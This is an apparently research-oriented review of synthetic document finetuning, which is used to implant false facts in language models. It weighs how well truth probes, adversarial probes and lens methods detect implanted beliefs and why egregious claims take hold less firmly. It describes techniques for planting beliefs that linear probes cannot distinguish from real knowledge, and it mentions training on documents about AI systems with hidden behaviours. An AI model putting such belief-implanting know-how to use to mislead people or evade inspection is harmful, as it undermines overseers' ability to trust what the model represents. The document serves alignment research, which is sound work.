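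A probe could learn to recognise the wording of true statements. To check this, *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained classifiers on wording alone, and they did little better than chance on most of the standard sets of true and false statements. In both a 13-billion-parameter and a 70-billion-parameter model, probes trained on comparisons between numbers correctly classified 97% of statements about Spanish translations, compared with 49% for the wording classifier.

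Probes don't always transfer well between kinds of statement. Probes trained on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" statements were 55% accurate in the larger model and 7% accurate in the smaller one. The smaller model's probe had apparently learned to detect whether the first number was larger, which makes a "larger than" statement true and a "smaller than" statement false. Transfer also depends on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes from some early layers classified simple statements almost perfectly but got nearly all the negated versions backwards, while probes from the middle layers classified both well.

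Even a probe that transfers widely may respond to something that usually accompanies truth rather than to truth itself. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that truth probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is. This is a serious problem for research on plausibility, because a probe that tracked likelihood would tend to score egregious claims lower than plausible ones, regardless of which claims the model had accepted.

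It is also uncertain whether models use what the probes detect. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that shifting activations along a probe's direction changed a model's judgements of truth. But *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found consistent truth directions only in more capable models, and leaves open whether those models rely on them when they answer.

### Standard probes on implanted facts

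Slocum and colleagues trained logistic-regression probes on layer 35 of Llama 3.3 70B, near the middle of the network. The 200 training examples were multiple-choice questions, each with a right or wrong answer attached. For example, a question might describe a Colombian airline, followed by an answer classifying it as a company (right) or as an artist (wrong). The researchers checked that the probes also worked on other simple true and false statements.

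They then applied the probes to the two-option questions about each implanted fact, once with the false answer attached and once with the true one. They counted a success when the probe classified the false version as true and the true version as false. SDF and prompting both had high success rates for most kinds of fact, but not for the most egregious ones.

After training, the probe classified the implanted fact as true and the claim it replaced as false. This swap is stronger evidence than a high reading for the implanted fact alone, because if training had only blurred the difference between true and false statements, both readings would have ended up near the middle.

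However, prompting also scored well, even though prompted models often give up their claims when challenged, so a reading of "true" evidently does not guarantee that a model will keep a claim. When the researchers added the warning that the model had just learned something false, the readings fell more for prompted models than for SDF models, as their answers had.

The test format may also limit what the readings add to the behavioural results. Each test statement ends with the chosen answer, such as the letter B. The model may then represent whether it would have chosen B, in which case the probe largely repeats the two-option question. When Slocum and colleagues used ordinary conversations instead of multiple-choice questions, the SDF models' readings were more moderate. But the original model's readings also favoured the false versions, so the probes seem to have been unreliable on this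 format. The published gravity example also calls the cubic formula the "inverse square law", so it is unclear what the correct reading would be.

An egregious fact can get a high probe reading after SDF. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, SDF raised the reading for location-dependent arithmetic from 0.40 to 0.94. The reading for the bad baking advice, which is less absurd, rose only from 0.09 to 0.47. The final readings fit the starting readings better than they fit human judgements of absurdity, but two facts are too few to establish a pattern.

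### A harder test with sixty topics

A standard probe could classify an implanted claim as true even if the model represents it differently from genuine knowledge. To look for such a difference, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a single copy of Llama 3.1 8B, using 40,000 synthetic documents for each. They also included 20 topics on which they had not trained the model. They trained probes on layer 15 to separate true from false statements on 59 of the 60 topics, tested them on the remaining one, and repeated this for each topic.

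These probes are called adversarial because their training examples include implanted falsehoods labelled as false. A probe can use any linear feature that distinguishes these falsehoods from true statements, provided that the feature also works on a topic absent from the training examples. Without the 20 true facts, a probe could succeed by classifying as false whatever the model had recently learned from synthetic documents.

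The probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods but missed all the false events from after the knowledge cutoff and three of the five from before it. Slocum and colleagues conclude that the model represents these most plausible facts in a way that no linear probe can distinguish from genuine knowledge.

That claim is a little too strong, because a search at one layer with 59 training topics can miss a feature. A nonlinear probe, or one at another layer, might have done better. The result is also less surprising for events after the cutoff, because the model had never read what really happened and so had no knowledge of the truth to contradict the false version.

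The events from before the cutoff are more informative, but some are obscure. For example, an 8-billion-parameter model may never have learned whether Jedek still has speakers. It would be useful to know whether, before training, the model could state the true outcomes of the three events that escaped.

Slocum and colleagues repeated the test without the 20 implanted true facts, so that the probe could also use signs of synthetic training. The probe then identified false events from before the cutoff better, although it still largely failed to detect two of the five. It still classified all the events from after the cutoff as genuine.

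### Why detection does not show disbelief

A probe that separates implanted falsehoods from genuine facts may be detecting a difference unrelated to whether the model accepts the falsehoods as true. Similarly, a person might remember exactly which claims came from a sensational magazine and still believe them.

Slocum and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to investigate what their adversarial probe had found. This kind of network breaks activations down into many features, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable kind of text. They built a difference-of-means probe from all 60 topics, compared its direction with each feature's, and examined the 20 closest matches.

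Some of these features have an obvious connection with truth. One that responds to false claims about geography and history, such as Toronto being the capital of Canada, pointed towards "false". So did one that responds to conspiracy theories. A feature that responds to classification labels, especially "true" and "false", pointed towards "true".

One of the less expected features responds to hypothetical scenarios, such as hitting a baseball pitched at 90% of the speed of light, and it pointed towards "false". The model may treat implanted facts as what-if stories, which would be a kind of disbelief, or the feature may be responding to their subject matter. Physics writers often discuss what would happen if gravity followed a different law, so a text about inverse-cube gravity would resemble a what-if scenario even to a model that accepted the claim. The match with conspiracy theories has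 a similar explanation, since one of the egregious facts is that Western intelligence services invented the Berlin Wall.

Two more features pointed towards "true", one that responds to whatever is statistically or socially normal and one that responds to cautious or traditional choices. Slocum and colleagues suspect that the probe relied on the tone of the synthetic documents, which use words of surprise far more often than ordinary web pages. If so, the probe had partly learned to detect strangeness. Researchers could check this with surprising truths, such as the fact that a day on Venus is longer than a year there. If the probe also classified those as false, its classification of egregious facts would be weak evidence that the model disbelieves them.

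Implanting a fact changes a model's activations even on text unrelated to that fact. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* compared models before and after narrow training, including 20 models with implanted false facts, on the first few tokens of random web text. The differences in activations revealed the subject of the training. When the researchers amplified these differences and added them to a trained model's activations, the model produced text resembling its training documents. An AI agent with access to this information identified specific details of the training over 30 times better than agents that could only chat with the models.

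Mixing ordinary text into the training mostly removed these traces. Slocum and colleagues normally do this, but left out the web pages when they implanted 40 facts at once, to save computing time. Their 8-billion-parameter model may therefore have carried stronger traces than their usual models. The implanted true facts help control for this, but only to the extent that the documents for the true and false facts were similar in style.

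Detectable marks can still matter in practice. Slocum and colleagues point out that a sufficiently intelligent model that knew about SDF might notice the marks and infer that the marked claims were false.

### Training the model to sort its own facts

Fabien Roger, a co-author of Wang and colleagues' SDF study, proposed training a model to recognise 50 of its 100 false facts and seeing whether it then identified the rest. Roger thought the existing behavioural tests gave decent evidence about the fairly weak models of April 2025, but doubted that anyone could trust such tests with a powerful model that understood its situation, because it might be able to identify the false facts and choose not to show it.

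The training is meant to remove that choice. Roger argues that a small number of labelled examples is very effective at getting a model to actually try. If a model could tell its implanted facts from its genuine ones, training on 50 labelled facts would probably bring out that ability, and the model would then apply it to the rest. Roger expected the SDF models of the time to fail this standard by learning to sort the implanted facts from the genuine ones.

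The adversarial probe resembles this test but is weaker, since it can use only one linear feature from one layer. A model learning to sort its own facts can use all of its layers, and can reason if the researchers allow it. If it still could not sort them, that would be much stronger evidence than a failed probe that an implanted belief was indistinguishable from a genuine one.

If the model succeeds, the result is harder to interpret. The model might have represented the implanted facts as false all along, or the training might have taught it to label surprising claims false. If the fact is egregious, such as an inverse-cube law of gravity, even a model that had fully absorbed it could infer from planetary orbits that it must be wrong, and the 50 labelled examples would prompt that inference for the first time. Implanting equally surprising true facts, with documents in the same style, would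 help to separate these explanations.

### Counting words for falsehood inside the model

Sutradhar and Roger's method needs no labelled statements. It uses a Jacobian lens to translate a model's intermediate activations into words. At each layer, the lens applies a linear map that approximates how activations there affect the final layer. The model's own output step then converts the result into a ranked list of tokens. These are roughly the words the activations would lead the model to produce, even if they never appear in its answer.

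The researchers took the top ten tokens at each position and counted how many came from a list of 50 terms such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken". Of these, 35 were Chinese, because Qwen3-8B's intermediate activity often translates into Chinese words. They averaged the count over layers 16 to 28 of the model's 36. One set of readings comes from the point where the model has just finished reading a fact in its prompt, before it has written anything:

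| Model | Fact in the prompt | Average falsity words in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Trained with SDF on one false fact | That fact | 0.006 |
| Trained with SDF on one false fact | False facts from other SDF models | 0.324 |
| Trained to accept any fact in a tag | True | 0.010 |
| Trained to accept any fact in a tag | False | 0.013 |

After SDF, an implanted fact produced no more falsity words than a true fact did in the original model. This is good evidence that the model doesn't recite the claim while internally labelling it false. But the averages combine facts of different plausibility, so they don't show whether egregious facts still produced more of these words than plausible ones.

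The SDF models also produced fewer falsity words than the original model when given false facts they had not been trained on. If the sets of facts were comparable, training on one falsehood made the models less likely to represent other falsehoods as false.

Falsity words are an imperfect sign of disbelief. The list includes "confusion" and "misunderstanding", which could also appear when a model reads a true statement about a common error. Fine-tuning might also change how a model represents falsehood, so that a lens built for the original model no longer detects it. Sutradhar and Roger addressed this by fitting a new lens to each trained model, and the results barely changed.

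The researchers also tested plainly false statements unrelated to the training. Without the tag, these statements produced 1.74 falsity words in the original model and between 0.31 and 0.34 in the models trained to accept tagged facts. Inside the tag, they produced 1.46 in the original model and close to zero in the trained models. The training had therefore reduced the internal response to false statements in general, and the tag removed almost all of what remained.

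If the lens measures acceptance, the model should give up facts more easily when their readings contain more falsity words. Sutradhar and Roger tested this by contradicting the model twice in conversation. For the model trained only on tagged documents, the readings did not predict which facts it would keep (a correlation of 0.03). Another version was trained further with reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for using the fact without citing the prompt. That version kept facts with more falsity words less often (a correlation of −0.37).

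### Damage to other judgements of truth

Implanting one false fact can change how a model represents unrelated truths. One independent experiment used difference-of-means probes on 40 plainly true or false statements, such as that the Great Wall is in China or that Shakespeare wrote *The Hunger Games*. The table shows the probes' average readings before and after training Llama 3 models on different material. The gap is the difference between the readings for true and false statements in the 8-billion-parameter model, calculated before rounding.

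| Training material | Examples | 3B: true | 3B: false | 8B: true | 8B: false | 8B: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.94 | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| False baking advice | 40,000 | 0.94 | 0.18 | 0.83 | 0.04 | 0.78 |
| False dwarf planet | 60,000 | 0.96 | 0.17 | 0.76 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Location-dependent arithmetic | 80,000 | 0.92 | 0.14 | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.67 |
| Flight-booking dialogues | 80,000 | – | – | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.88 |
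| Conversations with an assistant | 80,000 | – | – | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.89 |
| Mathematics | 80,000 | – | – | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.75 |

All three false facts narrowed the gap, and fitting a new probe after training did not restore it. The mathematics data had no falsehoods added to it, but it narrowed the gap to 0.75, more than the baking documents did. A large change of subject or style may therefore be enough to narrow the gap, whether or not the new material is false.

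The amount of training could also explain the order of the three false facts. The gap shrank steadily as the number of documents rose from 40,000 to 80,000, so the arithmetic claim may have shrunk it the most because it had the most documents rather than because it was the most absurd. Equal numbers of synthetic documents about true facts would have been a better control.

In the smaller model, false statements began to look truer, while nearly all of the change in the larger model came from true statements looking less true.

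A related kind of damage makes a model worse at distinguishing real things from invented ones. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) call this reality drift in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, and they devised the real-or-fictional test that Sutradhar and Roger later used. In Sutradhar and Roger's experiment, the models' average probability of answering "real" was 0.938 higher for real things than for invented ones before SDF, and 0.620 higher afterward. The gap shrank entirely because the models accepted more invented things as real.

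Nutter and colleagues implanted five false facts in Qwen3-14B, and the difference they measured fell from 87 to 67 percentage points. Training on documents that described AI systems with hidden behaviours, such as promoting themselves, had a much larger effect, reducing the difference to 31 points. After that training, the model gave the Tyrell Corporation, a company from the film *Blade Runner*, a 53% chance of being real, up from 3%.

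In truth probes on the same models, the average reading for made-up things rose only from 45% to 50%, while the reading for real things fell from 76% to 60%. This resembles the result for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, where most of the change was a drop in the readings for true statements. Judging by their answers, the models seem to accept claims more readily after training, but the probes suggest that they distinguish real things from made-up ones less clearly. Either the two methods measure different things, or the training moved the activations away from those on which the probes work best.

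Researchers could test each trained model on false claims that were absent from its training data and initially as plausible as the implanted one. This would help separate uptake of the implanted claim from a general tendency to represent false claims as true.

A belief can be implanted without causing much reality drift. Nutter and colleagues also trained a model on documents about one of the hidden behaviours before giving it instruction training. It accepted the invented things in those documents as real, but its belief in other made-up things rose by only 5 percentage points. They also trained the additional weights on the earlier version of a model and added them to the finished one, a technique they call grafting. For the five false facts, this avoided 73% of the drift on made-up things, although the false beliefs were somewhat weaker. Much of the damage therefore seems to come from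 training a finished chat model on synthetic documents rather than from the false belief itself.

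## Whether stronger training removes the effect

Slocum and colleagues normally stop after one pass through 40,000 synthetic documents. With more training, an egregious fact might take hold as firmly as any other. If so, researchers could implant any claim, and implausible ones would just need more training.

### How an equal push can look like rejection

Log-odds make this explanation precise. Suppose a claim has log-odds L before training, and a given dose adds the same amount d to the log-odds of every claim. The probability after training is then

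P′ = σ(L + d), where σ turns log-odds back into a probability

The table shows how pushes of 5, 10 and 15 would change three invented claims:

| Probability before | Log-odds before | After +5 | After +10 | After +15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | −0.8 | 0.98 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |
| 0.001 | −6.9 | 0.13 | 0.96 | above 0.999 |
| 0.000001 | −13.8 | 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.77 |

All three claims received the same +5 push, and a second one raises the middle claim to 0.96. But someone who saw only the results of the first push would probably conclude that the model had accepted the claim that started at 0.30 and rejected the other two.

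A push that adds d to a claim's log-odds lifts its probability above 50% only if the log-odds started above −d. For a push of 5, the claim must start with a probability above about 1 in 150. The final probability rises from 10% to 90% as the starting log-odds increase by 4.4. Slocum and colleagues plotted the starting scores of their 24 facts on a scale from 0 to −30, where a change over 4.4 units would look like a fairly sharp cutoff. The S-shaped curves they used to predict success from those scores have the same general form as the curve relating starting log-odds to final probability.

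A threshold seen at one amount of training is therefore not evidence that a model rejects any claims. If it does reject some, its belief in them should level off short of full belief as training increases.

There is some evidence that separate influences on a model add up in log-odds. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, studied how readily an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model adopts an unusual persona, such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist. They put up to 128 examples of the persona's answers in the prompt, then asked whether a new statement was something the model would say. They also steered the model by adding a vector to its internal activations that pointed towards the persona. Their formula for the persona's log-odds is

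L = b + am + γN¹⁻ᵅ

where b is the starting log-odds, m is the strength of the steering, N is the number of examples, and a, γ and α are constants fitted to the data. Predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's behaviour. As the examples accumulated, the behaviour changed slowly at first, then suddenly, then levelled off. Steering towards the persona made the sudden change come after fewer examples.

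Personas are not factual claims, and neither intervention changes a model's weights. The result therefore makes an additive model reasonable for prompts but doesn't show that SDF works the same way.

The number of examples needed depends heavily on the exponent α in the formula. If every example added the same amount, a claim that started at 0.001 would need about 8 times as many examples to reach even odds as one that started at 0.30. In the experiments, later examples added less than earlier ones. With α at 0.5, the claim that started at 0.001 would need about 66 times as many. If synthetic documents have similarly diminishing returns, an egregious fact could seem impossible to implant at every dose researchers have tried.

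### Improbable text is not learned more slowly

Assuming an equal push underestimates how fast a model learns an improbable claim from text that states it. SDF uses the same kind of loss as ROME, so its push on each word is also proportional to 1 − P and is strongest for the words to which the model assigns the lowest probability.

An idealised learner shows how much this matters. Suppose it adjusts only the log-odds of one claim, and that each training step adds 0.01 × (1 − P):

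| Probability before | Steps to reach 0.5 | Steps to reach 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 140 | 2,240 |
| 0.001 | 790 | 2,890 |
| 0.000001 | 1,480 | 3,580 |

The claim that starts at 0.001 takes more than five times as long to reach 0.5 as the one that starts at 0.30, but only 29% longer to reach 0.95. Most of the training happens when P is already high and each step raises it only a little. By the time the more plausible claim reaches 0.95, the less plausible one is at 0.93.

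Real models also seem to learn a lot from surprising text. *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025) found that learning a single new text can change a model's answers on unrelated subjects. After training on a text that used the word "vermilion", a model also gave that word as the colour of human skin, polluted water and sand, although it had previously been highly confident in other answers. The less probable a text's keyword was before training, the more it spread to unrelated contexts afterwards. The spread occurred mainly when the keyword's initial probability was below about one in a thousand.

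A model can call sand vermilion without accepting what the text said, so this is evidence of a strong effect rather than of belief. But it is also evidence against the idea that egregious facts show less uptake because models learn the words slowly. The difficulty more likely arises when a model has to apply what it learned in a situation unlike the training documents, such as the side-by-side test.

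### More documents, and more varied ones

Slocum and colleagues trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents. The models typically began to favour the false version somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens. At 10,000, subtle falsehoods and false events from before the cutoff already scored highly on open questions and two-option questions. Scores for egregious facts kept improving up to 40,000 documents, as did scores on the side-by-side test.

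We would expect this if egregious facts follow the same curve as the others but start further back. However, the experiment tested only two egregious facts, the baking advice and the "ignore below" claim, so it doesn't show how more documents would affect uptake of the inverse-cube law.

Wang and colleagues, whose egregious facts do include that law, also found that more documents increased belief in every model they tried. When they trained Llama 3.3 70B for more passes through the same documents, all their scores rose. For egregious facts, training all of the model's weights worked better than training low-rank adapters.

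The number of distinct training documents also matters. In another experiment, Slocum and colleagues kept the number of training steps fixed but used fewer distinct documents, so the model saw each one more often. Removing most of the documents did not reduce uptake of the more plausible facts, but it did reduce uptake of the egregious ones. When they used 2,000 distinct documents, each repeated 20 times, instead of 40,000 distinct documents, the score for the "ignore below" claim on open questions fell from 80% to 50%.

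Egregious facts may therefore need variety more than plausible ones do, but the numbers can be explained without this. A fall from 80% to 50% is a loss of 1.4 in log-odds. The same loss would take a plausible fact only from 98% to 92%, which could easily go unnoticed in an average of a few facts. Repeated documents also have less effect because, as a model memorises a document, its words become more probable and 1 − P shrinks, so each further pass adds less.

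Moderate repetition can even help. In *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, Højmark and Scheurer (2026) describe using the method at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. They kept total training at about 20.5 million tokens and compared one, three, five and seven passes through correspondingly smaller sets of documents. In several experiments, three passes gave the best recall and the largest change in later tasks. They did not compare plausible facts with implausible ones, so repetition might still be worse for egregious facts.

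The honey replication, *How Can You Tell if You've Instilled a False Belief in Your LLM?*, is also somewhat reassuring, because its scores were similar to those for Wang and colleagues' egregious facts. After three passes through its documents, scores on the four tests were between 0.48 and 0.78. Wang and colleagues' facts scored roughly 0.45 to 0.8 after a similar amount of training on about three times as many distinct documents. The comparison is rough because the facts differ and the replication gives by-eye estimates of Wang and colleagues' scores.

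Variety also matters much more for loosely related tasks than for direct questions. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, a million tokens of paraphrased universe contexts did about as well on the side-by-side test as a million tokens of documents. Slocum and colleagues found that plain explanatory text, not written as a news article or textbook, did worse than documents for the same number of tokens.

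The same million tokens might add a lot to a claim's log-odds on one test and very little on another, so a single number can't describe the effect of a given amount of training. Scaling up a method also doesn't always make it stronger. For example, generating extra rewrites of each claim did not consistently improve AlphaEdit.

### Smaller adapters and larger models

An egregious fact might need a larger change to the weights than a restricted training method allows. Slocum and colleagues tested a very tight restriction by reducing the rank of their adapters from 64 to 1. A rank-1 adapter can make only the kind of change that ROME makes, though to many weight matrices instead of one. The rank-1 model showed much less uptake after one pass through the 40,000 documents, but uptake was strong again after ten passes. More training can evidently make up for a very restricted method, at least for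 the facts they tested.

Comparing models of different sizes is a less direct test of the strength of training. Larger models have learned more that contradicts an egregious fact, so they should be harder to change if models reject claims because of such conflicts. But Slocum and colleagues did not find that larger models were harder to change in the Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 families. Scores on open questions were about the same at every size because they were already close to the maximum. On two-option questions and the side-by-side test, larger models tended to favour the false version more.

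The researchers also trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, using synthetic conversations instead of documents. SDF worked especially well on these models, and best on the largest. But Gemma 3 models and Qwen 3 models with reasoning turned off sometimes scored about 20% lower than Llama on the two-option question and the side-by-side test. Slocum and colleagues developed the SDF recipe on Llama 3.3 70B, so it may suit that model best.

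For egregious facts alone, Wang and colleagues found no decline on either test in the Claude models, several GPT models, or a set of models that had the same architecture and training text and differed only in size. The last comparison is the most informative because newer commercial models differ from older ones in many ways besides capability.

These results count against the simple view that a model that knows more is always harder to train into a false belief, but larger models may still be more resistant. A larger model may give a false claim lower log-odds before training and also learn more from each document, as Slocum and colleagues suggest. These two effects could cancel out and leave the final score unchanged. To separate them, researchers would have to report how much each claim's log-odds changed as well as their final value.

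### Whether the curves level off

None of these results shows belief in egregious facts levelling off below full belief as the amount of SDF increases. The scores that stop rising are mostly near the top already, such as those for plausible facts on open questions. On the side-by-side test, egregious facts have the most room to improve, and more training was still raising their scores.

That is only weak evidence that they would eventually reach full belief. A score that is still rising at the highest dose could level off at 60%. Slocum and colleagues used only four doses, and at the two lowest, the models had barely begun to favour the false version. Even the standard dose of 20 million tokens is tiny compared with the text a model is first trained on.

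The side-by-side test may also be harder because it shows the model the true account, which is itself evidence for the truth. This could lower the model's score even if it had not rejected the implanted fact. If influences add up as they did in the persona experiments, the test might subtract a fixed amount, say 4, from every claim's log-odds. A plausible fact believed at 99.3% on open questions has log-odds of 5, so belief would fall to 73% on the side-by-side test. Belief in an egregious fact would fall from 80% to 7%. A model could then use an egregious fact but fail to endorse it on the side-by-side test, even though the test subtracted the same amount from the log-odds of plausible and egregious facts.

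The clear weakness in this explanation is that the true account of gravity fits so much else the model has learned that it is probably much stronger evidence for the model than the true account of the Kansas vote. The subtraction would then be larger for the egregious fact, so a lower starting point would not be the only problem. Researchers could check by plotting each fact's log-odds against dose for both tests. The lines for egregious facts should run roughly parallel to the others if the method is only too weak, but flatten if something in the model counteracts the training.

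Højmark and Scheurer tried a technique that could help with this. They ran the model from before training alongside the trained one and exaggerated the difference between their scores for each possible next word:

amplified score = trained score + α × (trained score − original score)

The difference between two words' scores is the log-odds of one against the other. If training has moved an answer's log-odds from L to L + d, amplification moves them to L + (1 + α)d. With α = 1, the shift doubles, and an answer whose probability had risen from 0.001 to 0.13 would rise to 0.96. Højmark and Scheurer found that amplification had an effect, but not enough of an advantage over slightly longer training to be worth running two models. They did not vary plausibility, which would be easy to add.

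Stronger training also has a practical limit. Amplification exaggerates every change from training, including unwanted ones, and longer training can do further damage. Højmark and Scheurer found that even with normal amounts of SDF, 2% to 10% of responses from OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b trailed off into random text or something resembling a web page. Bigelow and colleagues found that steering stopped having its regular effect when they made it too strong. If a model appears to fully believe an egregious fact only when it can no longer answer properly, it's hard to say that it has come to believe it.

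### Beliefs that start near 0 or 1

If extreme beliefs resist change, they should move less during training. The independent experiment that measured the effect of SDF on other judgements of truth in two small Llama 3 models found the opposite. These are its probe readings for the implanted claims themselves, with the change converted to log-odds:

| Implanted claim | Model | Before | After | Change in log-odds |
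|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad baking advice | 8B | 0.09 | 0.47 | +2.2 |
| Bad baking advice | 3B | 0.27 | 0.80 | +2.4 |
| Location-dependent arithmetic | 8B | 0.40 | 0.94 | +3.2 |
| Location-dependent arithmetic | 3B | 0.68 | 0.89 | +1.3 |
| New dwarf planet | 8B | 0.85 | 0.94 | +1.0 |
| New dwarf planet | 3B | 0.94 | 0.99 | +1.8 |

The three readings that started below 0.5 all moved further than the three that started above it. This fits training that makes larger updates for less probable claims. But there are only six readings, rounded to two decimal places, and the three claims had different numbers of documents.

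The experiment also measured statements that the researcher had not implanted. For each implanted fact, these were 20 statements that the fact made more likely, 20 negations of those and 20 unrelated controls. For example, the discovery of a dwarf planet makes it more likely that schools have updated their science curricula. Readings that were low before training rose the most, and those that were high fell the most. The rank correlation between the starting reading and the change averaged −0.67 for the likely consequences and −0.39 for their negations.

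This could be regression to the mean. A reading near 0 or 1 is often extreme partly by chance, so a second reading will tend to be closer to the middle even if nothing systematic has happened. Suppose that the readings before and after training are equally spread out and have a correlation of r. The correlation between the starting reading and the change is then

−√((1 − r) / 2)

If r is 0.7, this gives −0.39, so moderate random disturbance is enough to explain the result for the negations. To get −0.67 from random disturbance alone, r would have to be only about 0.1, which means that training had almost completely reshuffled the readings. Alternatively, training may have moved all the readings closer together, which would also make the correlation more negative. It probably did so to some extent, because in the same experiment it reduced the gap between plainly true and plainly false statements.

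The control statements showed no systematic trend, which seems to count against regression to the mean but doesn't rule it out. A probe always gives the same reading for the same activations, so any random variation in its readings has to come from changes made by training. Those changes are probably larger for statements close to the subject of the documents than for unrelated ones, so regression to the mean could affect the consequences and negations but barely affect the controls.

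The finding is still useful evidence that an extreme starting value doesn't stop a belief from changing. It doesn't show that extreme beliefs are easier to change, and for most of the statements, any change was a side effect of the training rather than its target.

### Training on thousands of facts

Another way to strengthen training is to use more facts. Sutradhar and Roger did this with the Qwen3-8B model they trained to accept any fact in a tag, varying the number of training facts from 100 to 10,000 with 100 documents per fact. On simple questions, belief in unseen facts rose from 0.09 in the original model to 0.65 after 100 training facts and 0.86 after 10,000. In log-odds, the first 100 facts added 2.9, and the other 9,900 added only 1.2.

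Adding documents per fact stopped helping much sooner than adding facts. With 40 training facts, the model acted on an unseen fact in 46% of responses after 10 documents per fact, 56% after 100 and 57% after 500. The test facts were not in the training documents, so this plateau, well below full belief, reflects a limit on how well the model learned to trust the tag. Training on more facts raised belief further.

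The method also worked on false claims from two public datasets, such as "Kuching is a province of Taiwan," chosen because the original model rejected them. As the number of training facts increased from 100 to 4,000, belief without citing the prompt rose from about 0.16 to 0.6 for these claims, compared with a rise from 0.54 to 0.76 for the researchers' own test facts. The public claims gained about twice as much in log-odds, 2.1 against 1.0. This is more consistent with implausible claims needing more training than with a barrier that training can't overcome, although the two sets of claims also differ in style.

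Reinforcement learning strengthened the method further, and the model matched SDF on some tests. But the training rewarded the model for using a fact without citing the prompt, which is almost the same as the researchers' measure of belief, so the model may just have learned not to mention the prompt. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, trained on tagged documents without this reward, acted on the facts about 90% of the time but did so without citing the prompt in at most 20% of responses.

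More training on other facts helped persistence less. On questions about consequences and numerical estimates, the 8-billion-parameter model used egregious facts nearly as often as a model trained with SDF on the specific fact. But when the researchers contradicted the model twice in conversation, it kept its claims less often than the SDF models did, and egregious facts were among those it had more trouble keeping.

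The other weak point was events after the knowledge cutoff, which is surprising if plausibility determines persistence. These facts contradict nothing the model has read about the events, so they should be the easiest to keep. The model tends to cite the prompt for such events, but that cannot fully explain the results under challenge, because the researchers told the judge to grade only the model's final conclusion. The model might also back down more quickly on these events because it has nothing besides the prompt to support the claim.

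Another explanation is that many of Sutradhar and Roger's events are not very plausible. Their examples include the disappearance of Jupiter's Great Red Spot, a sudden 47-metre thickening of the East Antarctic ice sheet and a new fundamental force. By contrast, many of the false events that Slocum et al. and Wang et al. used were less dramatic than what really happened. If the model gave Sutradhar and Roger's events low log-odds before training, their weakness under challenge would fit the usual ordering by plausibility. Repeating the challenge with unremarkable events from after the cutoff would show whether the original events did poorly because of their date or their implausibility.

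## Other causes that could produce the pattern

Besides having a lower starting probability, egregious claims usually contradict more of what a model has learned than plausible ones do. They may also be harder to write good documents about, less readily recalled during a task, and harder to score fairly. Any of these differences could lower their measured uptake, even if the model did not treat them as implausible and the training was strong enough.

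### Conflict with connected knowledge

A single false claim, such as the inverse-cube law of gravity, can conflict with other facts. For planets on circular orbits, the real law makes the length of a planet's year grow as r^1.5, where r is its distance from the Sun. The inverse-cube law makes it grow as r². A universe context could keep the Earth's year at 365 days by changing the gravitational constant G. But Mars is 1.524 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, so its year would then last 1.524² = 2.32 Earth years instead of the observed 1.88, and Jupiter's would last 27 instead of 12. No value of G gives all three planets their observed years. Unless the documents also give the other planets new years, the model is left with a law and a set of orbits that contradict each other.

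The Kansas vote needs far less repair. One paragraph is enough to cover the margin, the turnout and the abortion ban that followed.

On this explanation, training teaches the model the cubic law but leaves most of what it had already learned about orbits unchanged. When a question draws on both, the model's answer will shift back towards the real law. This fits the behaviour of the gravity model, which used the cubic law in physics problems but rejected it when looking for errors.

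However, models can be good at explaining contradictions away. The SDF models of Slocum and colleagues did so when shown conflicting facts. Sutradhar and Roger give examples from models that had a false fact in the prompt. One model accepted the claim that the Titanic sank near Hawaii in 1925 after hitting a whale, and made up a 1920 rebuild of the ship and a Pacific route that opened in 1923. Another accepted the claim that Bill Gates and Paul Allen founded Microsoft in Seattle in 1978. When shown records of a 1975 office in Albuquerque, it called the office "an early operational location".

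These examples come from answers that a judge had already counted as belief, so they show what models can do but not how often they do it. A model also has to invent only one detail to make a wrong founding date fit with other facts, but it would have to invent many to do the same for a wrong law of gravity.

To isolate the effect of unresolved contradictions, researchers could write two sets of documents about the cubic law with the same number of tokens. One would cover only the formula and its history, and the other would also work through the planets' years, the tides and the Moon. If unresolved contradictions are holding the claim back, a model trained on the second set should do much better on the side-by-side test. A similar addition to the Kansas documents should make little difference. The truth probes in *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* could help because they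 track the likely consequences of an implanted fact.

Supporting detail may matter. Sutradhar and Roger report that models act on false facts more when the prompt presents them as a narrative, but a narrative also differs from a bare statement in length and style.

### Whether egregious claims get worse documents

Slocum and colleagues tested which qualities of a document most affect uptake. They started with poor documents that contradicted the universe context in places, supported it only vaguely, and contained obvious signs of machine writing, such as "[Name Here]". They then had a Claude model revise the documents with a different aim each time. Making the documents more consistent with the universe context and making them state its content more directly each improved uptake substantially. Making them more realistic mattered much less.

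This could put egregious claims at a disadvantage. The model that writes the documents has learned that gravity follows an inverse-square law, so it may mistakenly state the true fact more often than it would when writing about an obscure vote. The published test conversation gives the cubic formula but calls it the "inverse square law", which looks like this kind of mistake, although the conversation was not part of the training documents.

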